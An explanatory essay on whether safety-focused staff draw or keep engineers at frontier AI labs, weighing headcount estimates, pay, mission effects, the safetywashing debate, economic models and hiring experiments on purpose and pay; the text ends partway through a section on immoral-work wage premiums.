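# Do safety-focused colleagues draw engineers to frontier AI labs, and what else does?

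## The claim and the people it concerns

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are the best known. They compete hard for engineers and employ people whose job is to keep AI from doing serious harm. Some observers argue that other engineers join or stay at a lab partly because of these safety staff. Others respond that most engineers come for the pay, the interesting work, the impact or a belief in the technology.

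Take an engineer who builds the software that trains large models and has no special interest in AI risk. She has offers from two labs at about the same pay. One employs many respected safety researchers and the other hardly any. Does that affect her choice? If she joins the first lab and the safety researchers leave a year later, does she leave too?

The answer matters most to the safety researchers. If their presence draws in engineers who make models more powerful, then taking the job has a downside they may not have considered. It would also give them some leverage, because if they left, the lab might lose some of those engineers too.

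### Who works at a frontier lab

Capabilities researchers work to make models more powerful, for instance by finding better training methods. Infrastructure engineers keep the huge clusters of chips running, and product engineers turn the models into something customers will pay for. Safety researchers study how to make a model do what people intend, what goes on inside it, and what it could help a malicious user do. Policy staff draft a lab's rules for releasing models and deal with governments. It can be hard for outsiders to tell who does what, because a generic title like "member of technical staff" can cover several of these jobs.

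Here, a safety-focused employee is anyone whose job is to reduce serious harm from AI, or who took their job mainly for that purpose. Many of them are concerned with existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. An infrastructure engineer who joined a lab because she feared catastrophe counts as safety-focused, even though an organisation chart wouldn't show it. Anthropic once had many such employees. According to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and most of its early staff came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers.

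The labs do not publish how many safety staff they have. The best public estimate comes from a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), which compared investment in safety roles to a rounding error beside the money that goes into more powerful systems. Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, gives the numbers. When the labs declined to supply any, Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to crawl LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

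The estimate could be too high or too low. Glass.ai counted temporary fellows and even people in bug bounty schemes, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. It also included work on problems unrelated to extinction, such as chatbots that feed a user's psychosis. But a crawl of public pages will miss people who say little about their jobs online. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the numbers were too low, though none offered better ones. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its own safety staff "materially understates" the true number because safety work runs through all its key teams. That may well be so, but even if the true total were twice as high, more than nine in ten employees would be doing other work. Because the crawl looked for safety work, it doesn't show how many people in other jobs came for safety reasons.

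The count of 119 safety staff, made in March, is also getting old. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to its share prospectus, as cited by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Dividing 119 by 5,300 gives 2.2%, but the 5,300 includes six more months of hiring than the 119.

Where an engineer works within a lab probably matters more than how safety-focused the lab's staff are on average. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger thezvi finds a stronger sense of responsibility among Anthropic's technical staff than at other labs, but also reports conversations suggesting that much of the company does not share it. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew. An engineer who joins a product team now may rarely meet safety-focused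 colleagues, whereas one who joined the company in 2021 worked mainly among them.

### Four claims that people run together

One version of the argument is that safety-focused colleagues attract recruits, and another is that they keep the engineers a lab already has. One could easily be true without the other, since a recruit knows a lab mostly by reputation, while someone who has worked there for two years knows the people.

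A different claim, and a common form of the argument, is that a lab's safety mission attracts or keeps engineers, regardless of who else works there. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, says that labs are scared their staff will conclude that they are the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep talent. That claim is about how a lab behaves, so it could be true even of a lab with no safety team.

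Finally, safety staff might attract only people like themselves. Economists use the word sorting for the process by which people with different values end up at different employers. If sorting is all that happens, the engineer with the two offers feels no pull, and the lab gains mainly people who were worried about AI to begin with. (Some of those people may still end up making models more powerful, so this version does not let safety researchers off the hook completely.)

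There are signs that people sort themselves into or out of Anthropic by their views on AI risk. In NDTV's opinion column *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, former employees describe a house view on existential risk that was difficult to contradict, which gives people who disagree one more reason to work elsewhere. But the lab also selects for its culture. Znews' *Bên trong văn hóa của doanh nghiệp AI nghìn tỷ USD*, a Vietnamese account of a Washington Post investigation, describes culture interviews even for administrative and policy jobs, and one applicant who had to read essays by the chief executive, Dario Amodei, beforehand. Screening like this will fill a lab with mission-minded engineers even if none of them came for the colleagues.

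### Colleagues or mission

The colleague effect is how much the presence of safety-focused employees changes an engineer's wish to join a lab or stay there. The mission effect is how much the lab's stated purpose, policies or leaders change that wish, whoever the colleagues are.

An engineer can judge a lab's mission without knowing any of its safety researchers, and Anthropic's legal structure is a good example. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. An engineer might find this structure reassuring or think it is only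 for show.

Mission and colleague effects can be hard to separate in real decisions. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls choosing between Anthropic and a two-month contract with OpenAI's governance team around the end of 2022. He was leaning towards OpenAI, where he would have worked with a friend. Then an Anthropic co-founder took him aside after lunch to talk about how to make AI go well, and told him that serious people in Washington were watching the technology closely and trusted him. Vendrov now thinks that was when he decided to join. This looks like a mission effect because the co-founder was a leader, but also like a colleague effect because he was a safety-minded person Vendrov would be working with. Vendrov is writing from memory, and he already cared about how AI would turn out, so his account is weak evidence about engineers who don't.

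Data on a lab's reputation cannot separate the two effects, because the things that make up a reputation tend to occur together. According to *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, its author's social circle takes for granted that Anthropic puts the most effort into making AI go well, followed by DeepMind and OpenAI, with Meta and xAI further down. If a survey found that engineers prefer the labs at the top of this ranking, we still wouldn't know why. Anthropic has safety researchers, founders who constantly talk about risk, and a public-benefit charter, so if an engineer picks it over Meta, we can't tell from her choice which of these attracted her.

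The same problem affects the press coverage. Lazzaro (2024) suggested that distrust of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, might be helping Anthropic attract researchers. The distrust had grown after Helen Toner, a former board member, said Altman had misled the board about safety. If Lazzaro was right, researchers were reacting to a leader's conduct, which is evidence for a mission effect but doesn't show whether colleagues also attract them.

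An engineer could also come to admire a lab's safety record because of how the lab presents it, even if the safety team stays the same. Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had advertised for someone to shape how it presents its technical safety work to outsiders, and that Anthropic and the AI company Cohere had listed similar roles. Critics use the term safetywashing for presenting a lab as safer than it is, for instance to recruit staff or reassure the public. An advertisement for a communications job doesn't prove safetywashing, since the lab may have real safety work to describe.

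An engineer can like his colleagues and still leave because of what the work is for. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi quotes Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google, where his DeepMind team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. He "loved the people" but thought AI was already progressing too fast. He is only one engineer, though, and he doesn't say whether the people he loved had anything to do with safety.

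### Other reasons to take the job

Pay is the obvious rival explanation. Base salaries for staff software engineers at Anthropic run from $350,000 to $850,000, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, and equity can be worth far more than salary. The Week's *Anthropic* reports that nearly all of the company's 5,300 employees were millionaires after its share sale in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Amodei worries that people are joining the lab for the wrong reasons. Interviewers there reportedly ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero.

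Anyone who wants the job can guess the right answer to that question. This is why economists distinguish stated preference, what people say they want, from revealed preference, what their choices show. One way to measure revealed preference is the compensating differential, which is the extra pay a worker needs to accept a job with a feature they dislike, or the pay they give up for one they like. If the engineer turned down an extra $50,000 to work with the safety researchers, and the jobs were otherwise equal, that would put a rough dollar value on having those colleagues. Equity makes this hard to calculate in practice. Someone who took a lower salary at Anthropic in 2022 may have been sacrificing money for the mission or betting shrewdly on the shares, and an outsider can't tell which.

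The appeal of able colleagues is harder to separate from the appeal of safety-focused ones, because safety researchers are often able. According to Znews, more than ten current and former Anthropic employees told the Washington Post that they believed they were solving the world's most urgent problems alongside excellent people, but excellent people aren't necessarily focused on safety. If an equally distinguished robotics group would have attracted an engineer just as strongly, then the engineer joined for the colleagues' talent rather than their focus on safety.

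Prestige also draws engineers. One who joined Anthropic in 2021 felt that people thought more highly of them for working there. Frontier labs also attract engineers who want to train models at the largest scale, because few employers can afford the chips. Some engineers join out of curiosity, and some expect AI to cure diseases or make people much richer and want to help.

The belief that someone will build powerful AI anyway can strengthen the mission effect in one engineer and remove it in another. The Week cites the journalist Jasmine Sun, who describes Amodei as convinced that powerful AI might destroy humanity and that survival depends on his company building it before less responsible competitors do. An engineer who agrees with him has a reason to choose the most careful lab. Another might conclude that her refusal would change nothing, and take the best offer she gets from anyone.

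These motives are compatible with the claim, which is only that engineers come *partly* because of safety staff. A small preference for such colleagues can decide between two close offers. The evidence has to show that engineers would choose differently if the safety staff were different and the rest of the offer stayed the same.

### What would count as evidence

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
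|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused colleagues attract recruits | Engineers prefer a job with a safety team to an otherwise identical one, or accept less pay for it, and an equally able team in another field has a weaker pull | The safety team makes no difference once pay, policies and leaders are the same |
| They keep existing staff | After safety researchers leave, the engineers who worked closely with them quit more often than engineers elsewhere in the same lab | Departures stay flat, or rise just as much in teams that had no contact with them |
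| The lab's mission attracts or keeps engineers | Applications or departures shift after a change of policy or leadership, while the safety team stays in place | Engineers ignore such changes |
| Safety staff attract only people like themselves | The pull appears among engineers who already worry about AI and vanishes among the rest | Engineers without that worry respond too |

Comparing retention rates (the share of a group of hires still at the company after a set time) across labs can't show whether engineers stay because of their colleagues, since the labs also differ in pay, growth, leadership and much else. Comparing teams inside one lab is better, because everyone there has the same leaders and the same charter. But even there, an engineer who quits a month after a respected safety researcher may miss the colleague, or may have learned something about the management from the way the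 colleague left. To tell which, someone studying this would need to know who worked with whom, who left and when, and what they knew at the time. The labs hold most of those records, and so far they have declined to say even how many safety staff they employ.

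## How safety-focused staff could affect who joins and who stays

Without the labs' staff records, researchers can still use economic theory to work out when safety staff would have a large effect on whether other engineers join or stay, and when they would have none.

### What a lab can save on pay

Compensating differentials, the pay gaps that offset differences in how pleasant jobs are, would exist even if everyone had the same tastes. But engineers probably differ in how much they value safety-focused colleagues, and those differences affect who takes which job and how large the pay gap is. Suppose a lab with a strong safety team competes with labs that have none. If it needs only a hundred engineers, it can hire people who are keen to work near safety researchers and pay them less than its rivals would. If it needs several thousand, it will run out of such people and have to hire engineers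 who don't care either way. They won't accept less than the going rate, and a company that pays newcomers more than existing staff for the same job usually ends up raising everyone's pay.

The pay gap that an outsider sees between a lab and its rivals depends on the last engineer to accept an offer, who may be very different from the average one. This matters for a fast-growing lab like Anthropic, which had 2,500 employees in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), less than half its September total. Even if Anthropic now pays as much as its rivals, many of its engineers might have joined for less.

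### An invented lab

Suppose a lab has 1,000 engineers. (The numbers in this example are invented, and the dollar amounts are per year.) Each engineer has ties to the lab worth $60,000, such as friends, a half-finished project or a dislike of changing jobs. Having safety-focused colleagues is worth a further $300,000 to 150 engineers, $120,000 to another 250, and nothing to the other 600, an average of $75,000 across all 1,000.

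Now a rival offers every engineer a raise. Engineers leave if the raise is worth more to them than what they would give up.

| Rival's extra pay | Stay if the lab has safety staff | Stay if it has none | Engineers the safety staff keep | Number kept if everyone held the average view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $100,000 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 1,000 |
| $200,000 | 150 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
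| $400,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $50,000 the ties alone keep everyone, so the safety staff make no difference. At $100,000 the ties alone are not enough, and 400 engineers stay only because of their safety-focused colleagues. At $200,000 the group of 250 leaves as well, because their ties and colleagues together are worth $180,000 to them. At $400,000 everyone leaves.

The last column shows why a survey that reported only the average value engineers place on safety colleagues would be misleading. If all 1,000 engineers valued those colleagues at $75,000, the safety staff would keep all of them at an offer of $100,000 and none at $200,000. The true figures are 400 and 150.

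The departure of safety researchers can also have a delayed effect on who stays, which makes the effect easy to miss. Suppose they all resign in a month when rivals are offering engineers an extra $50,000, and nobody follows them. A reporter could reasonably conclude that the other engineers didn't care. Then offers rise to $100,000, and the lab loses 1,000 engineers instead of the 600 it would have lost if the safety researchers had stayed. By then, few people would connect the extra 400 departures with the safety team.

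The example also assumes that nobody minds having safety staff. Some engineers might, for instance if safety tests delay their launches. If 100 of the 600 indifferent engineers would give up $20,000 a year to work without a safety team, those 100 would take the $50,000 offer, and the lab would lose 100 people because of its safety staff.

### Workers who care about the mission

Pay differences help explain who takes a job, but employers also care how hard people work once hired. Besley and Ghatak modeled both job choice and effort in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). They focused mainly on schools, hospitals and charities, but thought the same sorting of workers could matter at for-profit firms with social aims, such as the Body Shop.

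In the model, one employer hires one worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The chance of success equals the worker's effort, *e*, a number between 0 and 1. Effort lowers the worker's payoff by *e*²/2, so each equal increase in effort lowers it by more than the last. The employer can't see how hard the worker tries, and can only pay a fixed wage and add a bonus, *b*, if the project succeeds.

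Success is worth π to the employer and earns the worker a bonus *b*. A worker who shares the employer's mission also gets satisfaction worth θ from success. The worker weighs the total reward against the strain of working harder and chooses effort *e* = *b* + θ. An increase in satisfaction therefore raises effort as much as an equal increase in the bonus.

When the project succeeds, the employer keeps π − *b*, so the best bonus maximises (π − *b*)(*b* + θ). That gives *b* = (π − θ)/2 and effort of (π + θ)/2, as long as the worker has no better offer elsewhere. If the worker cares more about success than the employer does, the bonus is zero. In a made-up example where π is 0.6, a worker who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.3 and supplies effort of 0.3. A worker with θ of 0.2 gets a smaller bonus, 0.2, but supplies more effort, 0.4. The employer's expected profit, before the fixed wage,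 is 0.09 with the first worker and 0.16 with the second.

Besley and Ghatak then let employers and workers choose each other. Some care only about money, and the rest are split between two missions. A pairing lasts if no employer and worker would both gain by leaving their partners for each other. Only pairings of the same type meet this condition, because a pair with a shared mission has more to divide. Employers and workers therefore sort by type, even though all the workers are equally able. This result depends on everyone knowing everyone else's type, which is hard to learn in a job interview.

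In the model, competition for workers raises pay, but mission-minded workers still sort into mission-driven employers. When profit-seeking employers are short of staff, mission-minded workers can threaten to join them, so mission-driven employers may have to pay larger bonuses. Once the threat is strong enough to raise the bonus, the bonus follows the outside market but stays exactly θ below it. AI labs compete for scarce engineers, so this version of the model fits them best. Very high pay at a safety-minded lab is therefore compatible with its engineers caring a great deal about safety. Inferring their motives from pay would require knowing what they could have earned elsewhere.

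Evidence from hospitals gives the model some support. Besley and Ghatak cite studies in which for-profit hospitals relied more on performance bonuses for managers than nonprofit hospitals did. Nonprofit hospitals also tied their top managers' pay more closely to economic performance where managed care brought more competition. However, hospital managers are very different from AI engineers, and hiring experiments test the model's predictions more directly.

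The worker in this model has no colleagues, which is the bigger problem for the claim about AI labs. The model is a theory of the mission effect, since a mission can consist of what the organisation does, how it does it or who runs it. Besley and Ghatak (2016), in *Markets Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation*, came closer to a colleague effect. In their 2016 model, each firm employs two workers, who may be motivated or selfish, and produces something only if both make an effort. A worker whose pay depends on output then has a practical reason to want a motivated partner. But the worker wants that partner for their effort, and an engineer devoted to faster chips could work just as hard as a safety researcher.

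Safety staff could matter even in the 2005 model if they help keep the employer committed to its mission. Besley and Ghatak point out that motivated people are hard to recruit when they suspect the employer will abandon the mission. They see this as a reason to have trustees who protect the mission, as Anthropic's trust is supposed to. Safety researchers might serve a similar purpose, since they would notice a change of course early and could object or resign. An engineer might then value their presence without ever speaking to them. This effect of colleagues would depend on the mission, which is one more reason the influences of colleagues and mission are hard to separate.

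### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders call their own theory the "race to the top". In Fortune (2025), Dario Amodei contrasted it with a race to the bottom, in which companies rush out products without minding the risks. He explained how the theory applies to recruitment in a late 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*).

Amodei's main example was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Anthropic had co-founder Chris Olah and an early team work on it for three or four years with no commercial application. According to Amodei, "interpretability is often a draw" for people who join. He tells them to explain their choice to the places they turned down, and soon those places have interpretability teams too. Anthropic then loses its advantage and has to find another good practice to adopt first.

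This works only if visible safety work attracts people whom rival labs want. Amodei's remark is weak evidence that it does, because he was describing his own company's appeal as its chief executive and didn't say what jobs the recruits took. If they came to do interpretability themselves, the lab was attracting safety researchers, which nobody disputes. Some may also have come for the science without being worried about AI, since he and Fridman spent part of the interview marvelling at how beautiful the insides of the models are.

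The next premise, that rivals copy, has better support. In 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules that ties a model's safeguards to how dangerous it could be. The updated version of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says the policy seems to have influenced similar ones at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies followed within months. But they may have copied it for reasons other than recruiting. In the Fridman interview, Amodei said some companies copy because the example inspires them, some because they fear looking irresponsible, and some because their employees push for it. Those motives could drive a race to the top even if engineers ignored safety when choosing a job.

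Finally, the copying has to make AI safer. Anthropic can set an example only if it is near the front of the field, so it also has to build powerful models. Dubach (2026) reviews this thesis in *Two Anthropics*, a blog post based on a dozen of Amodei's interviews and many of his essays. Dubach thinks the belief that powerful AI will arrive with or without careful labs is holding up well, but the hope that Anthropic's example will make rivals safer is in trouble.

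Amodei also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he would rather have 100 very able people who share the mission than 1,000 of whom 800 were random employees of big technology companies. He argued that talented people are inspired and trust each other when they see that their colleagues are just as talented and dedicated. This argument isn't specific to safety, because a lab full of people determined to build superintelligence as fast as possible could enjoy the same benefit. He seems to think this benefit takes effort to maintain. Fortune reported that he told an interviewer in February 2026 that he spent a third or more of his time on Anthropic's culture.

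### Safetywashing

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt (2024) took the same attraction as a reason for safety researchers to stay away. He argued that looking serious about safety helps labs "recruit idealistic capability researchers", lobby politicians and sell to consumers. On this view, a safety researcher at a lab may speed up the capabilities work that worries her, even if she does none of it herself.

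Ellen argues that safety teams make a lab look safer but add little real safety, because he doesn't think anyone can make general-purpose AI systems safe at the rate the labs are scaling them up. In his view, idealistic engineers see the safety team, feel reassured and join, and then they work on making models more powerful. Another commenter, William the Kiwi, said that safety teams let people tell themselves the lab is at least doing something, so they take jobs that they would otherwise think twice about.

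Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to Remmelt, accepted that Remmelt's conclusion follows if safety teams do more for appearances than for safety, but he doubted that they do. Even rough techniques might keep AI systems safe long enough for them to help with harder safety problems. He also doubted that investors or regulators could tell a strong safety team from a weak one. If they can't, a good researcher who stayed away would hardly hurt the lab's image. Ellen called this a fair argument. It applies less well to engineers, who can read the team's papers and ask friends what its members are like.

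Other replies were about what safety staff do once they join a lab. Derek Shiller suggested that capabilities researchers would take safety more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone who was worried about it. Safety staff can also keep track of what the lab is doing, leave a record of internal warnings and blow the whistle if the lab behaves recklessly. Whistleblowing was the deciding issue for Ellen. He could believe that safety staff did some good by being there if they actually blew the whistle, but he wanted to know what they were waiting for.

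The lunch argument is that safety staff can change their colleagues' minds, but it's unclear how that would affect retention. An engineer who comes to share the safety staff's worries might feel more loyal to a lab that employs them, or might decide that nobody should be doing this work and quit. 80,000 Hours also warns safety-minded recruits that their colleagues may lead them to take the risks less seriously. By Glass.ai's count, other staff outnumber safety staff by roughly 28 to one, so a typical lunch table would have no safety researcher.

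Amodei and Ellen both assume that visible safety work attracts engineers, but they disagree about what happens next. Amodei expects rivals to improve their own safety work to compete for those engineers. Ellen expects the new recruits to make models more powerful while the safety work changes little. Proof that safety work attracts engineers would therefore strengthen both arguments without showing which is right. Evidence that rivals copy the safety work would also be ambiguous, because a rival that sets up a safety team only to look responsible is both competing as Amodei expects and safetywashing in Ellen's sense.

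Whether the attraction is good or bad depends partly on how much difference the extra engineers make. If a lab could replace each of them with someone equally good, Ellen would have less to worry about. 80,000 Hours thinks that high salaries and fast hiring suggest talent is a bottleneck, so more good applicants probably mean more work done. Whether the attraction is good also depends on whether the lab that gains the engineers behaves better than the others. Oliver Habryka, whom Remmelt quotes, worried that Anthropic's plan relied on trusting its leaders, and that without that trust Anthropic was just another competitor in an arms race.

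### What engineers are told to do

Several software engineers have asked Joe Rogero whether they should work at a frontier lab, and he says his answer is always no. He thinks most of the labs' safety work either helps them keep scaling or gives them an excuse to. He is also sceptical about whistleblowing, because junior staff may never see the most sensitive information, a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and evidence that alarms an insider may not convince anyone else. He suggests policy work or independent research organisations instead.

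80,000 Hours says whether to join a frontier AI lab depends on the role and the company. It thinks most jobs at these labs mainly speed up AI, but some in safety research, security and governance may be among the best ways to reduce the risk. It recommends investigating a lab's leaders before joining and being willing to leave, though high pay can make that difficult. It also says hoping to change a lab's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. In its more recent page for OpenAI staff, *What should you do next?*, it is more hopeful about employees' influence and says their concerns about the company's political activities led to clarifications and commitments.

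This dispute is partly about whether any lab could be responsible enough to be worth helping. 80,000 Hours thinks one might be. Rogero thinks no lab has a workable plan for controlling AI smarter than people, and doubts one more researcher would change that.

If engineers who worry about safety follow advice like this and stay away, those who do join will care less, on average, whether the lab has a safety team. If the 150 engineers at the invented lab who most value safety colleagues had listened to Rogero and never joined, the safety staff would keep 250 people instead of 400 at an offer of $100,000, and nobody at $200,000.

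80,000 Hours may draw safety-minded people to the labs through its job board. In 2023 Remmelt Ellen complained to its staff that the board listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic in IT support, software engineering and product management, under a heading that called them handpicked to help with the world's most pressing problems. 80,000 Hours later removed two of the jobs he had flagged. But Benjamin Hilton, replying to Ellen for the organisation, defended the policy and said that even non-safety roles at labs could be the best step for some readers. Engineers who apply through the board are relying on the lab's reputation and 80,000 Hours' judgement, so this is closer to being drawn by a lab's mission than by its staff.

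### How responsible people can staff an irresponsible company

A lab that attracts thoughtful, worried engineers might still behave recklessly. Vojta Kovarik has argued that a company could gamble with the world even if all its employees would rather it didn't.

One argument starts with a company that cares only about money. For such a company, going bankrupt and destroying the world are equally bad, because it ends up worth nothing either way. If caution is more likely to bankrupt it than recklessness is to cause a catastrophe, it will be reckless. Employees might object, but the company can hire people who don't believe in the danger, are too shy to speak up, or are in circumstances that make them compliant. This selective hiring can happen without anyone planning it, for instance if worried applicants keep failing a test of "culture fit".

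The company can also deal with objectors one at a time. If all its engineers refused to release a dangerous model, the company couldn't release it. But each engineer has to decide alone, knowing that if she refuses, she may lose her job and someone slightly less skilled may finish the work. The company can also keep the few people who understand a danger away from everyone else. Kovarik thinks such mechanisms play some part in real AI companies, though he doesn't claim they are the main ones. An OpenAI employee who replied to him agreed that selective hiring is real.

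His argument is a warning to any engineer who chooses a lab because its safety researchers impressed her at the interview. They may be as thoughtful as they seemed and still have no say over what the lab releases, so she would have learned much less about the lab than about her future colleagues.

Selective hiring also makes it harder to measure how much safety-focused colleagues influence engineers' decisions to join or stay. A lab that screens out worried applicants will employ few engineers who care whether the safety team stays, while a lab that screens for devotion to its mission will employ many. If the safety team resigned from both, the first lab might carry on and the second might lose half its engineers. That difference would reflect whom each lab had hired, so it would be a mistake to treat either lab's engineers as typical of the profession.

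## What hiring experiments show about purpose and pay

The most direct way to test whether safety-focused colleagues attract engineers would be to offer engineers jobs that differ in pay and safety team, and see which they choose. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, even with hypothetical offers, or tested how much pay AI or software workers would give up for an employer with a better safety record.

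The closest evidence on software workers comes from a survey in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), which asked 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States to rank what mattered to them in a job. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last, at 5.01, although every respondent's school taught AI ethics in some form. The ranking suggests that ethics matters less to them than pay, but it doesn't measure how much pay they would give up for it. A student who ranks ethics last might still take $10,000 less to avoid a job she thinks is harmful.

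Researchers have run better experiments in other kinds of work. These test whether people want to work for an employer that does good, or avoid work that does harm, so they are relevant to the mission effect, but none varies who the colleagues are.

### Accepting less pay

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, ran two experiments on people who didn't know they were being studied. In the first, she posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do tiny tasks for small payments. Her final sample was 434 workers in the United States. While they waited to hear whether they qualified for a one-minute job, about four in five read that the company gave money to charity, and the rest read nothing about its giving. Each worker then marked which payments, from nothing up to 30 cents, they would accept. The computer picked an amount at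 random, and only workers who had agreed to that amount could do the job, so asking for more than their true minimum could only lose them the work.

Workers who had read about the charity asked for an average of 14.0 cents, about 12% less than the 15.8 cents the others asked for, but the evidence is weak enough that chance might explain the difference. The effect was much clearer among workers with perfect approval ratings from past employers. Without the charity message, they asked for about 7 cents more than everyone else, and with it they gave up most of that premium.

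The second experiment involved more money. A real start-up advertised data-entry jobs on Elance, a website for freelancers, and told a random group of applicants that it hoped to have a positive impact on the community and the environment. Of the 79 people who bid, those who had read the message asked for $73 on average, while the rest asked for $131. That is 44% less, but a few very high bids inflate the difference. After Burbano adjusted for the bidders' backgrounds, the gap was $49, and it fell to $33 when she also left out the top and bottom 2% of bids. The message also mentioned excellent customer service, so some of the effect may not be due to social responsibility.

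The start-up had told applicants only what it hoped to do, so a few sentences about good intentions may be enough to lower bids. This fits the worry about safetywashing, although engineers choosing a career have more reason to check an employer's claims than freelancers bidding for a $100 job.

People may also respond to a good cause for selfish reasons. Burbano asked the Mechanical Turk workers how they interpreted the charity message. Those who took it as a sign that the firm treated its workers well asked for about 3 cents less than those who didn't. Feeling good about the charity made no clear difference. This is only a correlation, but something similar could happen at an AI lab. An engineer with no fear of AI might reason that managers who tolerate awkward safety researchers will probably treat her well too. Safety researchers would then attract even people who don't worry about AI,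 which the sorting explanation rules out.

### Applying in the first place

Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, looked at an earlier step, the decision to apply. They set up a real data-entry firm, with clients including Uber, where List was chief economist. In 2016 they advertised jobs at the firm on Craigslist in 12 American cities. The 1,103 people who replied each got a letter offering either $11 or $15 an hour. About half the letters contained four extra sentences explaining that some of the firm's clients were charities and that it charged them only what the work cost.

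| Hourly pay | Applied after the plain letter | Applied after the letter about charities |
|---|---|---|
| $11 | 30.1% | 38.2% |
| $15 | 40.8% | 49.4% |

The four sentences raised the application rate by about 8 percentage points, and the extra $4 an hour raised it by about 11. The two effects are described as comparable in the paper's abstract, but in the text the first is three quarters of the second. By that estimate, the sentences had about the same effect as an extra $3 an hour would have.

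Hedblom and colleagues give a 90% confidence interval of 8.0 to 8.7 percentage points for the effect of the charity message, which is implausibly narrow for groups of 250 to 310 people. A standard calculation from the application rates and group sizes gives about 3.5 to 13 points. The message probably brought in more applicants, but the effect of the raise is just as uncertain, so we can't tell from this experiment which one increased applications more.

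The firm then hired 170 of the applicants to record details from street photographs. This part of the experiment tests the prediction in Besley and Ghatak's model that people work harder for a mission they share. On some days workers read on their screens that the job was for a charity, and on others that it was for a business. By the paper's estimate, workers spent 24% less time on each photograph on the charity days, with hardly any loss of accuracy. The letter about charities had also attracted faster workers, who needed about 15% less time per photograph than people who had received the plain letter. Both estimates depend on a complicated statistical model, and 170 people is a small sample for such a model.

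If AI engineers behaved the same way, a lab known for safety would attract more and better capabilities researchers. Amodei would welcome that, but it would worry Ellen. This pattern would fit the Mechanical Turk result, in which the highest-rated workers responded most to the charity message. But the Elance bids didn't clearly show that better-qualified people responded more, and data entry requires different skills from designing a training run.

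### Scientists with several offers

Postdoctoral biologists are a closer match for AI researchers than data-entry workers are. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) examined whether these biologists accept lower pay for jobs that let them take part in science, for instance by publishing their work. He compared the job offers each person had received before accepting one, rather than running a randomised trial. The more scientific jobs paid less, even among offers from employers other than universities.

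The result disappeared when he compared offers across all the scientists instead of offers made to the same scientist. This is probably because the most capable scientists get offers with both more freedom and more money, so the two seem to go together across the whole group. Comparing average pay at Anthropic and Meta would have the same problem.

Data on rival offers to the same AI engineers would be very useful, but would still leave some doubt about why engineers accept lower pay. Employers that let scientists publish may differ from others in many ways that a salary comparison misses. Publishing also helps a scientist's career, so a scientist could accept less pay for it without any wish to do good.

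### Work that seems wrong

By contrast, if an engineer thinks frontier AI is dangerous, a lab has to pay her extra to overcome her reluctance. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) studied this kind of pay premium in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, using Swiss wages and two laboratory experiments.

The researchers first had students and members of the public rate how immoral various industries were, expecting weapons and tobacco to be among those rated badly. Then they matched the ratings to wages from 2010 to 2016. An industry rated one standard deviation more immoral paid between 7% and 15% more, depending on the list of industries and on who did the rating. These figures are adjusted for factors such as workers' age and experience, but industries differ in many other ways that could also affect pay.

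The first experiment removed most of those differences. In Zurich, 240 people competed for jobs advising a client, who had to pick one of ten options. Each of nine options earned the client a franc and added a child's malaria treatment to a UNICEF donation. The tenth earned the client nothing and removed a treatment from the donation. In some markets the job was to recommend one of the good options, while in others it was to recommend the bad one, with a written assurance that it would save the most children.

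Schneider and colleagues had already observed the participants in a game where lying earned more money, and 66 of the 240 had lied to their own advantage. When the job was harmless, nearly everyone offered to work. When it was harmful, those who had lied offered in 91% of rounds and the others in 62%. Harmful work also paid an average of 2.58 francs more per round, a large premium given that pay for harmless work settled at around 2.90 francs. The premium lasted through all 15 rounds, even though people who refused the work could see others being paid for it.

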